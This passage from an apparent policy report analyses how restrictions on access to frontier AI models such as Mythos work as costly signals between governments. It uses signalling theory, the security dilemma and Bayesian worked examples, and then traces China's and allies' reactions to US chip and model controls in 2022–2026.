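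In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Yoder explains that tying hands is appealing because a leader who means what she says never faces the penalty. Fearon acknowledged that the logic that rules out bluffing in his model doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

A government could tie its hands by publicly promising to restore a rival's access once a model passes a named test. It could sink costs by withdrawing the model from paying customers at home. Slantchev argues that military moves can do both at once, and so can a restriction on access. For example, a law that withdrew a model from everyone until it passed a test would reduce sales immediately and embarrass the government if it let the model back early.

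Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) adds two more types. A country that builds a military base abroad incurs installment costs, because it commits itself to years of upkeep. A country that builds bomb shelters incurs reducible costs, which it pays at once but partly recovers if war comes, because the shelters reduce its losses. In 2023, *Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown's CSET, applied all four types to AI. The last column of the table extends them to access restrictions.

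| Type of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's example from AI | Possible use in an access restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | A public promise to lift the restriction when the model passes a named test |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens | Large investments in testing facilities | Withdrawing the model from customers at home |
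| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems | Years of outside inspection of who uses the model |
| Reducible costs | At once, with some of it recoverable | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | A deposit that the government loses if it uses the withheld model for an attack |

The deposit resembles a proposal in Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals because such costs don't depend on anyone's disapproval, though no government has much experience with them.

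A leader's promises to a rival may do little to bind her, since voters may not care if she breaks them. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment which found that fear of public disapproval can make reassurances credible, but Yoder cites other experiments in which this effect was weaker than for threats, or absent.

Sunk costs are also weaker signals when the stakes are very high. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state on its way to overwhelming power gains even more from looking harmless than a restrained one does, so it will accept any up-front cost that the restrained state would. Lost sales from a six-month pause would be small compared with the value of dominance. Leaders and their aims also change, so one administration's restraint is limited evidence about the next. Most access restrictions involve much smaller stakes, and moderate costs can still be informative there,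 but they will become less so if models become powerful enough to decide conflicts between states.

### How a defensive step can look like a threat

A restriction may alarm a rival even if the government imposing it is only trying to protect itself. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) describes how many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. For example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

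Politicians often overlook this. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the NATO treaty was "aimed solely at armed aggression". He and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a country planning an attack had reason to fear it, just as only burglars fear a law against burglary. Jervis objects that, by this reasoning, any complaint is proof of guilt.

Chinese software companies could resent losing access to a useful model, and Beijing might fear the American agencies that still had it. An American official would therefore be wrong to assume that only hackers and spies could resent the loss. But a complaint doesn't prove innocence. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to the security dilemma that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

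The security dilemma almost disappears if states can tell defensive steps from offensive ones. Jervis's clearest example of a defensive weapon is a fortification, which can't move into enemy territory. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Many others are ambiguous, such as anti-aircraft missiles, which look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

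By this test, a published software fix is mostly defensive, since the rival can install it too. A secret list of unfixed flaws is more offensive, because it loses its value once the software's owner learns of them. A model like Mythos can help produce either. A rival therefore learns little from knowing that the United States has such a model, and more from whether American agencies report the flaws they find or keep them secret.

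Jervis considers the situation most dangerous when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell the two apart. Cybersecurity may be close to this, because AI has so far made flaws much quicker to find than to repair. Woodward and Rogoyski argue more cautiously that AI's effects on the balance between attack and defence are more mixed than headlines suggest.

States also compare a measure with what defence would require. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defensive reasons. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what the additional weapons were for.

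A rival can ask whether a model's danger explains a restriction on access to it. If the United States bars Chinese companies from a model that can find flaws in power grids, the danger explains the ban fairly well. If it also bars a Chinese-owned game studio from a model no better than one the studio can download, danger is a much weaker explanation, and Beijing will look for another motive.

### A worked example

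Bayes' rule shows how far a measure should change a rival's mind. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

A rival believes there is a 50% chance that those restricting access want to hold it back and a 50% chance that they want to limit misuse. For each motive, it also estimates the chance of a restriction on one actor and the chance of a restriction on all users.

| What the other government does | Chance if it wants to hold the rival back | Chance if it wants to limit misuse | Rival's new belief in "hold us back" |
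|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes only the rival | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% |
| Binds all users | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Imposes no restriction | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |

For the measure that excludes only the rival, the calculation is:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 = 73%

For the measure that binds all users, it is:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 20%

How a measure changes the rival's suspicion depends on how much more likely one type of government is to adopt it than the other. A hostile government is 2.7 times as likely as a cautious one to adopt the narrow measure, so that measure raises suspicion, while a cautious government is four times as likely as a hostile one to adopt the broad measure, which lowers it. If both were equally likely to adopt a measure, the rival would still put the chance of hostility at 50%, however much the government gave up to adopt it.

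The cautious government in the example binds all users only 40% of the time, because it also loses something by doing so. Yoder argues that this is typical of reassurance. States with good intentions often don't send the signals that would prove it, because those signals tend to involve losses even for them. A rival would be wrong to treat the lack of a broad restriction as strong evidence of hostility. With the numbers in this example, having no restriction reassures the rival almost as much as a broad one.

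The effect also depends on the rival's starting belief. If the rival is initially 90% sure that the other government wants to hold it back, the broad measure lowers this only to 69%. A government that gives up a valuable model to reassure a very distrustful rival may therefore be disappointed by the response.

Governments can also send mixed evidence, for instance by restricting all users of a model while denying the rival advanced chips. If the rival treated the two measures as independent, and the chip ban had the same chances as the narrow measure in the table, its estimate would be 40%. But it might instead see the general rule as cover for the chip ban, and then the rule would do little to reassure it.

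### When the result changes

The narrow measure looks less hostile if the rival is a likely source of misuse. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Anthropic attributed with high confidence the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. After such an attack, even a government with no wish to hold China back might exclude Chinese users. If the chance that a cautious government would choose a narrow measure is 0.7 instead of 0.3, the measure raises the rival's belief that the government wants to hold it back only from 50% to 53%.

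The broad measure can look more hostile if the restricting government keeps the model for its own military. Its companies and citizens still lose access, but the military gains an advantage over every other country. A hostile government might prefer this to excluding only the rival. Suppose it would now choose the broad measure 60% of the time and the narrow one 30%, while the cautious government's probabilities stay the same.

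| What the other government does | Chance if it wants to hold the rival back | Chance if it wants to limit misuse | Rival's new belief in "hold us back" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes only the rival | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Binds all users except its own forces | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |

The rival now finds a restriction on all users more suspicious than a restriction on one actor. This is a realistic problem for the United States because Anthropic has promised its government partners early access to models important to national security.

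A government would find it hard to prove that it was keeping a promise to bind its own forces. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would have to verify both that the models it knows about can't or won't do what it fears and that there are no powerful models it doesn't know about. To check for secret models, inspectors might have to track much of a country's computing power.

The example also assumes that a government has only one motive, when it may well have both. BIS's reasons for its remote-access rule included preventing misuse and protecting the military balance, the second of which is closer to holding a rival back.

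Yoder illustrates this kind of ambiguity with China's claims in the South China Sea. China might want the area for its natural resources, its military value, control over shipping, or national identity. The United States would worry much more about the military and shipping motives, so China has an incentive to say that it cares about resources or national identity. Similarly, the United States has an incentive to describe any access restriction as protection against misuse, and China knows this.

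Distinguishing the motives may not determine how Beijing responds, because a restriction can make Chinese developers fall behind even if Washington imposed it purely to prevent cyberattacks.

### Breadth that nobody chose

A broad restriction reassures a rival only if the government chose it despite its drawbacks. When a provider shuts out everyone because it can't separate the users a government wanted to exclude, as Anthropic did in June, the rival learns almost nothing about the government's aims from the extra breadth. The provider would have had the same difficulty whether the government wanted to limit misuse or hold a rival back. The rival should judge the government's motive by the order it issued rather than the shutdown that followed.

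The shutdown can still be evidence of poor planning. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that an agency is careless. A careless agency causes an accidental shutdown 60% of the time, and a careful one 10% of the time. After seeing a shutdown, the observer should raise the probability that the agency is careless to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.07), or 72%.

A reputation for carelessness makes an agency's later measures harder to interpret, because each one could be another mistake. But an agency can't keep explaining the same result as an accident. If it saw one order shut out its own country's citizens and then issued a similar one, it would be knowingly accepting that result, and the second order's breadth would start to count as a signal.

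The rival also has to recognise that the signal was unintentional. CSET warns that officials may misinterpret unintentional signals if they lack context. Companies add to the confusion because their motives can differ from their government's. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest cite. They might likewise mistake a restriction in Anthropic's own terms of service for American policy.

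### What UN sanctions achieved

Research on sanctions offers some evidence about what narrow measures accomplish. Targeted sanctions restrict particular people, companies or industries, partly to spare the wider population. *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* (Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues, 2018) presents data on those the United Nations imposed. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions* describes an earlier stage of the project, when it covered 56 episodes and recorded more than 280 variables for each. Sanctions on one country can include several episodes because their type and purpose may change over time.

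The researchers distinguish three purposes of sanctions, which Eckert set out in testimony to the US Senate: to coerce a target into changing its behaviour, to constrain its ability to do something forbidden, or to signal support for an international norm. According to Biersteker and Bergeijk, sanctions were effective 10% of the time when the aim was to coerce, and 27% of the time when it was to constrain or signal. The exact ratio deserves some caution, because 10% of 56 episodes would be only five or six cases.

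Restrictions on AI access can serve the same three purposes. A government might exclude a Chinese developer to make it stop distilling American models, to slow its progress, or to show that distillation is unacceptable. The UN record suggests that the first aim is less likely to succeed than the other two, which also often fail.

The percentages probably don't apply to restrictions on AI models. UN sanctions bind every country, whereas an American restriction leaves the target free to use Chinese models. UN sanctions also express the view of many governments, so they may be more convincing as a statement about norms. China and the United States can each veto sanctions in the Security Council, so the data can't show how either country responds when the UN sanctions it.

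In this research, "signalling" also means using a sanction to stigmatise a target that has broken a norm, which may persuade other countries to comply. This requires singling the target out, an impression that a government wants to avoid when it is trying to reassure a rival. A restriction that stigmatises China is therefore likely to fail as reassurance.

### Making a narrow measure less ambiguous

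A government may have good reasons to exclude a rival and still want to show that it has no wider aim. Yoder cites the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a threat such as "stop or I'll shoot" must come with a believable promise not to shoot someone who stops. Similarly, a Chinese developer that expects to stay excluded whatever it does has little reason to stop distilling.

Published criteria can make that promise more believable. A government that only wants to prevent misuse can safely state what a company must do to regain access, but a government that wants to hold the rival back would risk having to give it access. Suppose the narrow measure from the first example comes in two versions, and its original chances of 0.8 and 0.3 are divided between them.

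| Version of the narrow measure | Chance if the government wants to hold the rival back | Chance if it wants to limit misuse | Rival's new belief in "hold us back" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With criteria the rival could meet | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Without such criteria | 0.7 | 0.1 | 88% |

A government that excludes only its rival can reduce the rival's suspicion by publishing the criteria for the restriction. If it publishes none, the restriction looks even worse, because a cautious government would usually have published some.

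This works only if the rival could meet the criteria. A company can stop using fraudulent accounts or let auditors check its customers, but it can't easily change its nationality. The headquarters test and the list of arms-embargoed countries are clear and public, but a Beijing company can't qualify under them by changing its behaviour. The AI Diffusion Rule's security standards for data centres were more useful in this respect, although they didn't help companies from embargoed countries.

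Exit conditions specify when a restriction will end or what would bring it back, and they stop the government from adding demands later. United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* observes that targets can face demands that seem contradictory or keep growing, which makes mediation harder. The Commerce Department's letter of 30 June set no criteria for reimposing the controls on Anthropic's models, so a foreign government can't tell from it what would trigger another order.

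A government can also lift a restriction in stages. Jervis recommends dividing large bargains into small ones, because each side can see whether the other has kept its word and loses little if the other hasn't. An excluded company might first regain access to an older model, then to a newer one after six months of clean audits. Inspections give early warning of cheating, though they can't rule out a later change in intentions.

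Advance notice is better evidence of a government's motives when surprise would have been valuable. If a government announces a chip restriction 90 days ahead, the rival can use the time to rent more computing power, which a government determined to hold the rival back would be reluctant to allow. But notice is a poor test of motive when officials fear an imminent attack, because a cautious government would also want to act at once.

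Saying what a restriction does not cover can make the signal more credible. Yoder describes how the United States made its promise to defend Berlin more credible in the 1960s by admitting that it would back down over Czechoslovakia. BIS did something similar on a small scale when it exempted recommender systems from its remote-access rule. The exemption gave up some leverage over Chinese companies and made BIS's stated concern with advanced AI more believable.

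Private explanation is the easiest of these measures and the least convincing by itself, but it lets officials share evidence they couldn't safely publish, such as the details of a jailbreak. Patell and Guest classify private assurances as cheap talk but still consider them useful. Repeated conversations give a rival some evidence of what officials care about, help a government find out whether the rival believes its signals, and can be used by diplomats to negotiate costlier commitments. CSET similarly recommends dialogues and crisis exercises with competitors, in which each side can explain how it would interpret a measure before having to respond to a real one.

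## How China has answered targeted and general measures

If Beijing infers hostility from narrow restrictions, it should respond more sharply to measures aimed at Chinese companies than to measures that also bind Americans. The United States has restricted Chinese companies many times since October 2022. It has imposed almost no limits on AI that apply equally to its own companies, and developers, not the government, decided on the American pauses of August and September 2026. There is therefore much more evidence of how China responds to targeted measures than to general ones.

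It is also hard to tell whether a Chinese measure is a response to an American one. Close timing is some evidence, and an official statement naming the American measure is better. The strongest evidence is China withdrawing its measure when the United States withdraws its own, though China might still have planned the measure years earlier and later traded it for the American withdrawal.

### Chips and minerals, 2022 to 2025

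On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to protect its technological dominance, and in December China complained to the World Trade Organization. China did not restrict mineral exports until July 2023, but its later responses came much faster.

| American measure | Main target | China's next restriction on minerals | Time between them |
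|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Chinese buyers of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Export licences for gallium and germanium | Nine months |
| Wider chip controls, October 2023 | China, and countries through which chips might reach it | Export licences for more types of graphite | Three days |
| Controls on memory chips and 140 more companies, December 2024 | China's chip industry | Ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | One day |
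| Tariffs, April 2025 | Most of the world | Export licences for seven rare earths | Two days |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Much wider controls on rare earths | Ten days |

China dominates the supply of all these materials. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium, and manufacturers need rare earths for the magnets in cars, missiles and wind turbines.

The link between the first pair of measures is weak. Nine months separated them, and the Netherlands had announced its own limits on chipmaking equipment only days before China acted. China's licence requirement also covered exports to every country, and Beijing said it was not targeting any of them. Many people in Washington still treated it as retaliation. A requirement that covers every country does little to reassure one that expects China to refuse its applications.

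The link in December 2024 is strong because China acted within a day and named only the United States as a country it would stop supplying.

The American tariffs of April 2025 covered other countries as well as China and had nothing to do with AI, but they led to one of China's most damaging responses. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) attributes China's rare-earth controls to the tariffs and notes that the controls also cut supplies to other countries. This counts against the idea that broad measures look less hostile, but it isn't a clean test because China faced a higher tariff than most countries and had reason to feel singled out.

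Beijing sometimes responds with legal warnings instead of restrictions on minerals. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. It later softened this to a warning about the risks of using such chips. China's Commerce Ministry said the new wording left the guidance just as discriminatory, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). The ministry then warned that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped to, might be breaking Chinese law, according to Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. A data centre in Malaysia could thus have faced penalties from the US for using a Huawei chip and from China for refusing one. The link between the American measure and China's response is explicit here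 because the ministry named the guidance it was answering.

The largest escalation came that autumn. On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, and on 9 October China announced controls that covered even foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The Commerce Ministry complained about the Affiliates Rule when it defended its position a few days later. But Chinese officials are unlikely to have written such elaborate rules in ten days, so they had probably prepared them in advance.

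President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. After he met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and China suspended its October controls. This exchange is good evidence that Beijing uses its minerals to limit American technology controls, although the deal also covered tariffs and farm goods. The exchange doesn't show what Beijing thought the Affiliates Rule was for.

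### Chips that Beijing did not want its companies to buy

China has also resisted some American concessions. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits, and in July it agreed to let sales resume. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the H20. Nvidia denied building them in. In August, the press reported that officials were urging Chinese companies to avoid the chip.

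The American explanation of the concession may have contributed to China's response. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that the United States was keeping its better chips and wanted to sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 chip to China. Almost a year later his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, but that there was "a paucity of orders". He thought Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips instead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

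Weak demand for the H200 is easier to explain if Beijing already wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and welcomed a reason to push them, than if its only complaint was that America was denying it chips. But buyers may also have feared that Washington would cut off supplies again. And until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent newer Nvidia chips in other countries, which made buying older ones less attractive.

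### Mythos and China's own limits on models

Restrictions on models came later. Anthropic turned down a Chinese request for access to Mythos. The refusal was a weak signal about China in particular, because Anthropic already excluded Chinese companies from all its models and was withholding Mythos from nearly everyone.

Mythos may have made the American and Chinese governments more willing to discuss AI. On 24 April a US Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, calls the model one very important reason for its inclusion. American officials had seen what Mythos could do and expected China to have something similar within months. If they restricted access to American models and China did not restrict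 its own, criminals could get the same abilities from Chinese models.

Many of the Chinese experts the author describes were suspicious of this interest in safety. Some thought the United States negotiates limits when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. On this view, talks and export controls both serve to slow other countries down, so an American offer of common rules is weak evidence of American intentions. Others asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead the discussion.

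The June order gave China more reason to be suspicious, since Lutnick's letter named Chinese military intelligence as one of the dangers. Many Chinese researchers and company experts had been using American models through overseas proxies, which the authorities tolerated. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle for AI Model Supremacy* that by mid-July the authorities had told users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would let the United States monitor users. The instruction came only a few weeks after the order, but the link is uncertain. Beijing might have objected to the models anyway, and Chinese developers gain from losing a competitor.

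Reports also emerged in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models. MacCarthy goes further and writes that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users. He says Chinese leaders fear that the United States could use these models to attack Chinese networks, much as American officials fear the reverse. China could adapt the review it already requires before a model's release.

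Whatever Beijing was considering, it did not stop Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. If Beijing made developers keep the weights of the best Chinese models private, they would lose many of the foreign users they have won by giving models away. Imposing that rule despite the loss would be fairly convincing evidence that Beijing shares the American worry about misuse. It would also make China's controls look more like the American ones Beijing condemns.

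### The AI dialogue

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American side concentrated on misuse, including by China, and the Chinese side criticised American restrictions. Geopolitechs reports that some American participants complained privately that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials. A few months later, the United States hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China.

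The next attempt was part of the trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026 Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The negotiators excluded chip export controls, which had dominated the Chinese side's contribution in Geneva. Within a week the two governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

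News reports differ on whether the AI dialogue session due in November would be the first. China's Commerce Ministry says Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng already held one during the September talks (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

Chinese officials welcomed the AI dialogue with the United States. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Xi said at the White House that both countries had the ability and responsibility to develop and manage AI well. Five days later, Trump said he did not want to govern AI with Xi, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors (Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*).

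Beijing's aims for November appear in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account run by China's state broadcaster. It drew on people involved in the Chinese negotiations. They wanted the two countries to:

- agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
- settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't;
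- place AI in a wider exchange, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for more countries.

The first two aims would treat American and Chinese developers alike. Bessent's aims overlapped with them. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri similarly suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

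Checking such rules would be harder than agreeing on them. Geopolitechs explains that a thorough safety test may require access to a model's weights, code and training data. Some Chinese experts fear that American evaluators would use this access to gather intelligence, and these experts would probably consider it unacceptable. But without inspection, promises are difficult to verify. Chinese observers also worry that Congress or a later president could abandon an agreement after China had made real concessions.

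Both sides confirmed that the next session would be on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of early December, there appeared to be no public report that the two governments had held it or that either had cancelled it.

### Beijing's answer to the November rule

BIS issued its rule on rented chips after the dialogue was announced but before the planned session. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centres abroad, and another 7% from smuggled chips. The figures appear in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

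The Foreign Ministry responded on 17 November, the day after the announcement. Guo called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. He objected that the United States was suppressing Chinese industry and interfering in China's trade with other countries. The rule was broader than a ban on Chinese customers, because BIS also required licences for chips sent to five other countries. This wider scope did not reassure Beijing. It had little effect on American companies, which were exempt, and it let China complain about interference in its trade as well as suppression of its industry.

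The Commerce Ministry was firmer about how China might respond. "If the US persists, China will take countermeasures", it said in a statement carried by The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The ministry also called for a return to consultation. Its threat was conditional, which left room for a deal.

Both ministries said the rule contradicted understandings between the two leaders. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. Each side could accuse the other of breaking it. American officials had complained earlier in November that shipments of rare-earth magnets were too small and too slow. Beijing may have seen the rule more as a broken promise than as new evidence about American motives.

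An obvious countermeasure for China was to reinstate its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had suspended the ban after Busan, and the suspension was due to end on 27 November, eight days after the BIS rule took effect.

In the first days after the rule took effect, however, Beijing kept talking to Washington. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule came into force, and both described relations warmly. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the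 talks includes this. The following week, officials from both countries met in Beijing to discuss farm trade, as Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports.

Washington's messages about the rule were hard to reconcile. BIS stressed its support for legitimate trade, but John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said the rule "sends a message to the CCP" that America was serious about closing loopholes. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thought the controversy around the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive had driven the rule. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports both men's remarks.

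Chen Hong of East China Normal University gave Global Times a similar explanation. He considered the rule part of a policy of containment, but also described it as a hasty product of domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. A Chinese reader can therefore believe that America wants to contain China and still doubt that any particular measure was carefully planned.

Bessent's role makes it harder to keep safety talks separate from chip controls. He leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and he also pushed the rule through, according to a Politico report cited by Global Times. When he proposes joint safety measures, Chinese negotiators know he has just worked to reduce their country's computing power.

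### How China read the American pauses

The pauses of August and September 2026 came closest to a general measure. American developers stopped some of their training, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from all its customers. Chinese observers could have interpreted this as restraint, weakness or publicity, but there is too little evidence to establish which interpretation prevailed in Beijing.

Global Times attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown as a strategy for staying ahead, which doesn't exactly fit any of the three readings. One newspaper's attack is also weak evidence of what officials concluded in private.

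Some of the Chinese experts whom Geopolitechs described in May had already argued that if the United States were truly worried about frontier AI, it would strengthen its domestic rules instead of racing ahead. A developer that gives up revenue by pausing a dangerous model to fix it partly meets that standard. But its managers can reverse the decision whenever they like, and Trump's opposition to a slowdown made it difficult to see the pauses as American policy.

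Yuyuan Tantian was more hopeful in its post of 2 October, a few days after OpenAI shelved Astra. After talking to several people, including a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator, it concluded that the prospects for cooperation were better than a few months earlier. But it focused on how countries should report runaway models, not whether they should slow development. The post is better evidence that China took the summer's AI incidents seriously than that it credited American companies for pausing.

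How Chinese officials treat their own developers would be more informative. If they saw the American pause as restraint, they might ask Chinese companies to pause too. If they saw it as weakness, they would be more likely to urge those companies to catch up while the Americans waited. If they saw it only as publicity, they would have no reason to change course.

### Three explanations of the pattern

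The simplest explanation is that Beijing sees targeted measures as containment and responds accordingly, but its official language is only weak evidence for this. From 2022 to 2026, Chinese ministries accused the United States of abusing export controls to suppress Chinese technology, and Chinese analysts say that continued chip restrictions make American safety proposals hard to trust. But the ministries used much the same words for guidance on Huawei chips as for a rule threatening a large part of China's computing power, and a government that wanted to discourage restrictions would use this language whatever it believed.

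A second possibility is that Beijing retaliates where it has leverage, regardless of what a measure signals. This better explains the choice of minerals, the strong response to tariffs that covered most of the world, and the exchange at Busan. It fits the conciliatory days after the November rule only if we also assume that retaliation would have harmed China too, by endangering the truce. That assumption makes the explanation more realistic but also harder to disprove, since almost any response can be described as a sensible use of leverage.

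The remaining explanation is that American restrictions give Beijing a justification for what it already planned to do. China wanted to rely less on foreign chips well before October 2022. Its reluctance to buy the H20 and H200 after Washington allowed their sale fits this explanation, as does the speed with which it produced the rare-earth rules of October 2025. Investors also seem to expect restrictions to help Chinese chipmakers. On 17 November, shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International rose by as much as 9%, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6%. But Beijing suspended the October rules within weeks, which suggests that it valued them at least partly as something to trade.

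These explanations predict different responses to some future events.

| Event | Beijing reads targeting as containment | Beijing acts on leverage | Beijing follows existing plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington permits sales of a better chip | Chinese companies buy it, unless Beijing sees a trap | Chinese companies buy it | Beijing still discourages purchases |
| Washington imposes an equally costly limit on all countries, including itself | Beijing responds more mildly than to a targeted limit | Beijing responds about as strongly | Beijing uses the limit to promote Chinese suppliers |
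| Other countries begin to supply enough rare earths | Beijing looks for another way to retaliate | Retaliation weakens | Beijing keeps the controls that help its own industry |

My-side accounts from officials would help too, particularly records showing when they drafted a countermeasure and what they expected it to achieve.

Two tests that will come sooner concern the November rule. Chinese companies have more reason to buy the H200 now that renting chips abroad is harder. If orders stay low, a preference for Chinese chips is probably the main cause. If orders rise, cheap rentals were holding demand down. Beijing's decision on whether to revive the suspended mineral ban is also better evidence than the ministries' statements, because reviving it would put the truce at risk.

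For now, leverage best explains China's mineral controls, and existing plans best explain its reluctance to buy American chips. Many Chinese experts may sincerely see American policy as containment, but that belief alone doesn't predict when Beijing will retaliate. It may matter more in the safety talks, where China must decide whether to let American evaluators examine its models. A general restriction might make that decision easier, but this is untested because no American government has yet imposed one on its own AI companies.

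## How allies read restrictions that include them

Allied governments expect to be exempt from US restrictions. If Washington justifies a measure by pointing to China but also applies it to Britain and Japan, those governments learn that being an ally doesn't guarantee access. Beijing learns little from one more restriction because it already expects the United States to restrict it.

Allies also worry about losing access through US haste, carelessness or an unrelated trade dispute, whereas China tries to work out whether the United States wants to keep it weak. Britain and France can be fairly sure that the United States doesn't want to weaken them, but a hospital that lost a model overnight would have the same problem whatever the motive.

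In practice, the June order left allies no worse off than Americans, because Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. But the Commerce Department had restricted only foreigners, with no exception for friendly countries, and allied politicians reacted mainly to the order's terms.

### What allied leaders said

On 14 June the European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the order underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, meaning control over the technology it depends on.

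French politicians across the political spectrum drew the same lesson. Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* reports that Gabriel Attal, who leads President Emmanuel Macron's party, compared Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which much of the Gulf's oil travels. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, wanted more support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the radical left, wanted France to put national savings into digital infrastructure.

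At the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains on 17 June, Macron said he was glad that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but called the order "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). TechCrunch's *World leaders want American AI* (2026) quotes his warning that the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". He argued that this would hurt American AI companies as well as their European customers.

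Al Carns, who had resigned as Britain's armed forces minister earlier that week, said researchers, companies and hospitals had been studying or testing Fable 5 when a foreign government switched it off (reported by the Armenian news site mitk.am, 2026). The model had been on sale for only three days, so these trials are unlikely to have gone far. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, saw the cut-off as inevitable because the technology now shapes war.

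Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, said democracies should have free access to frontier AI to protect their critical infrastructure, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026). For its defence, India wants the same cyber abilities that led Washington to restrict the models.

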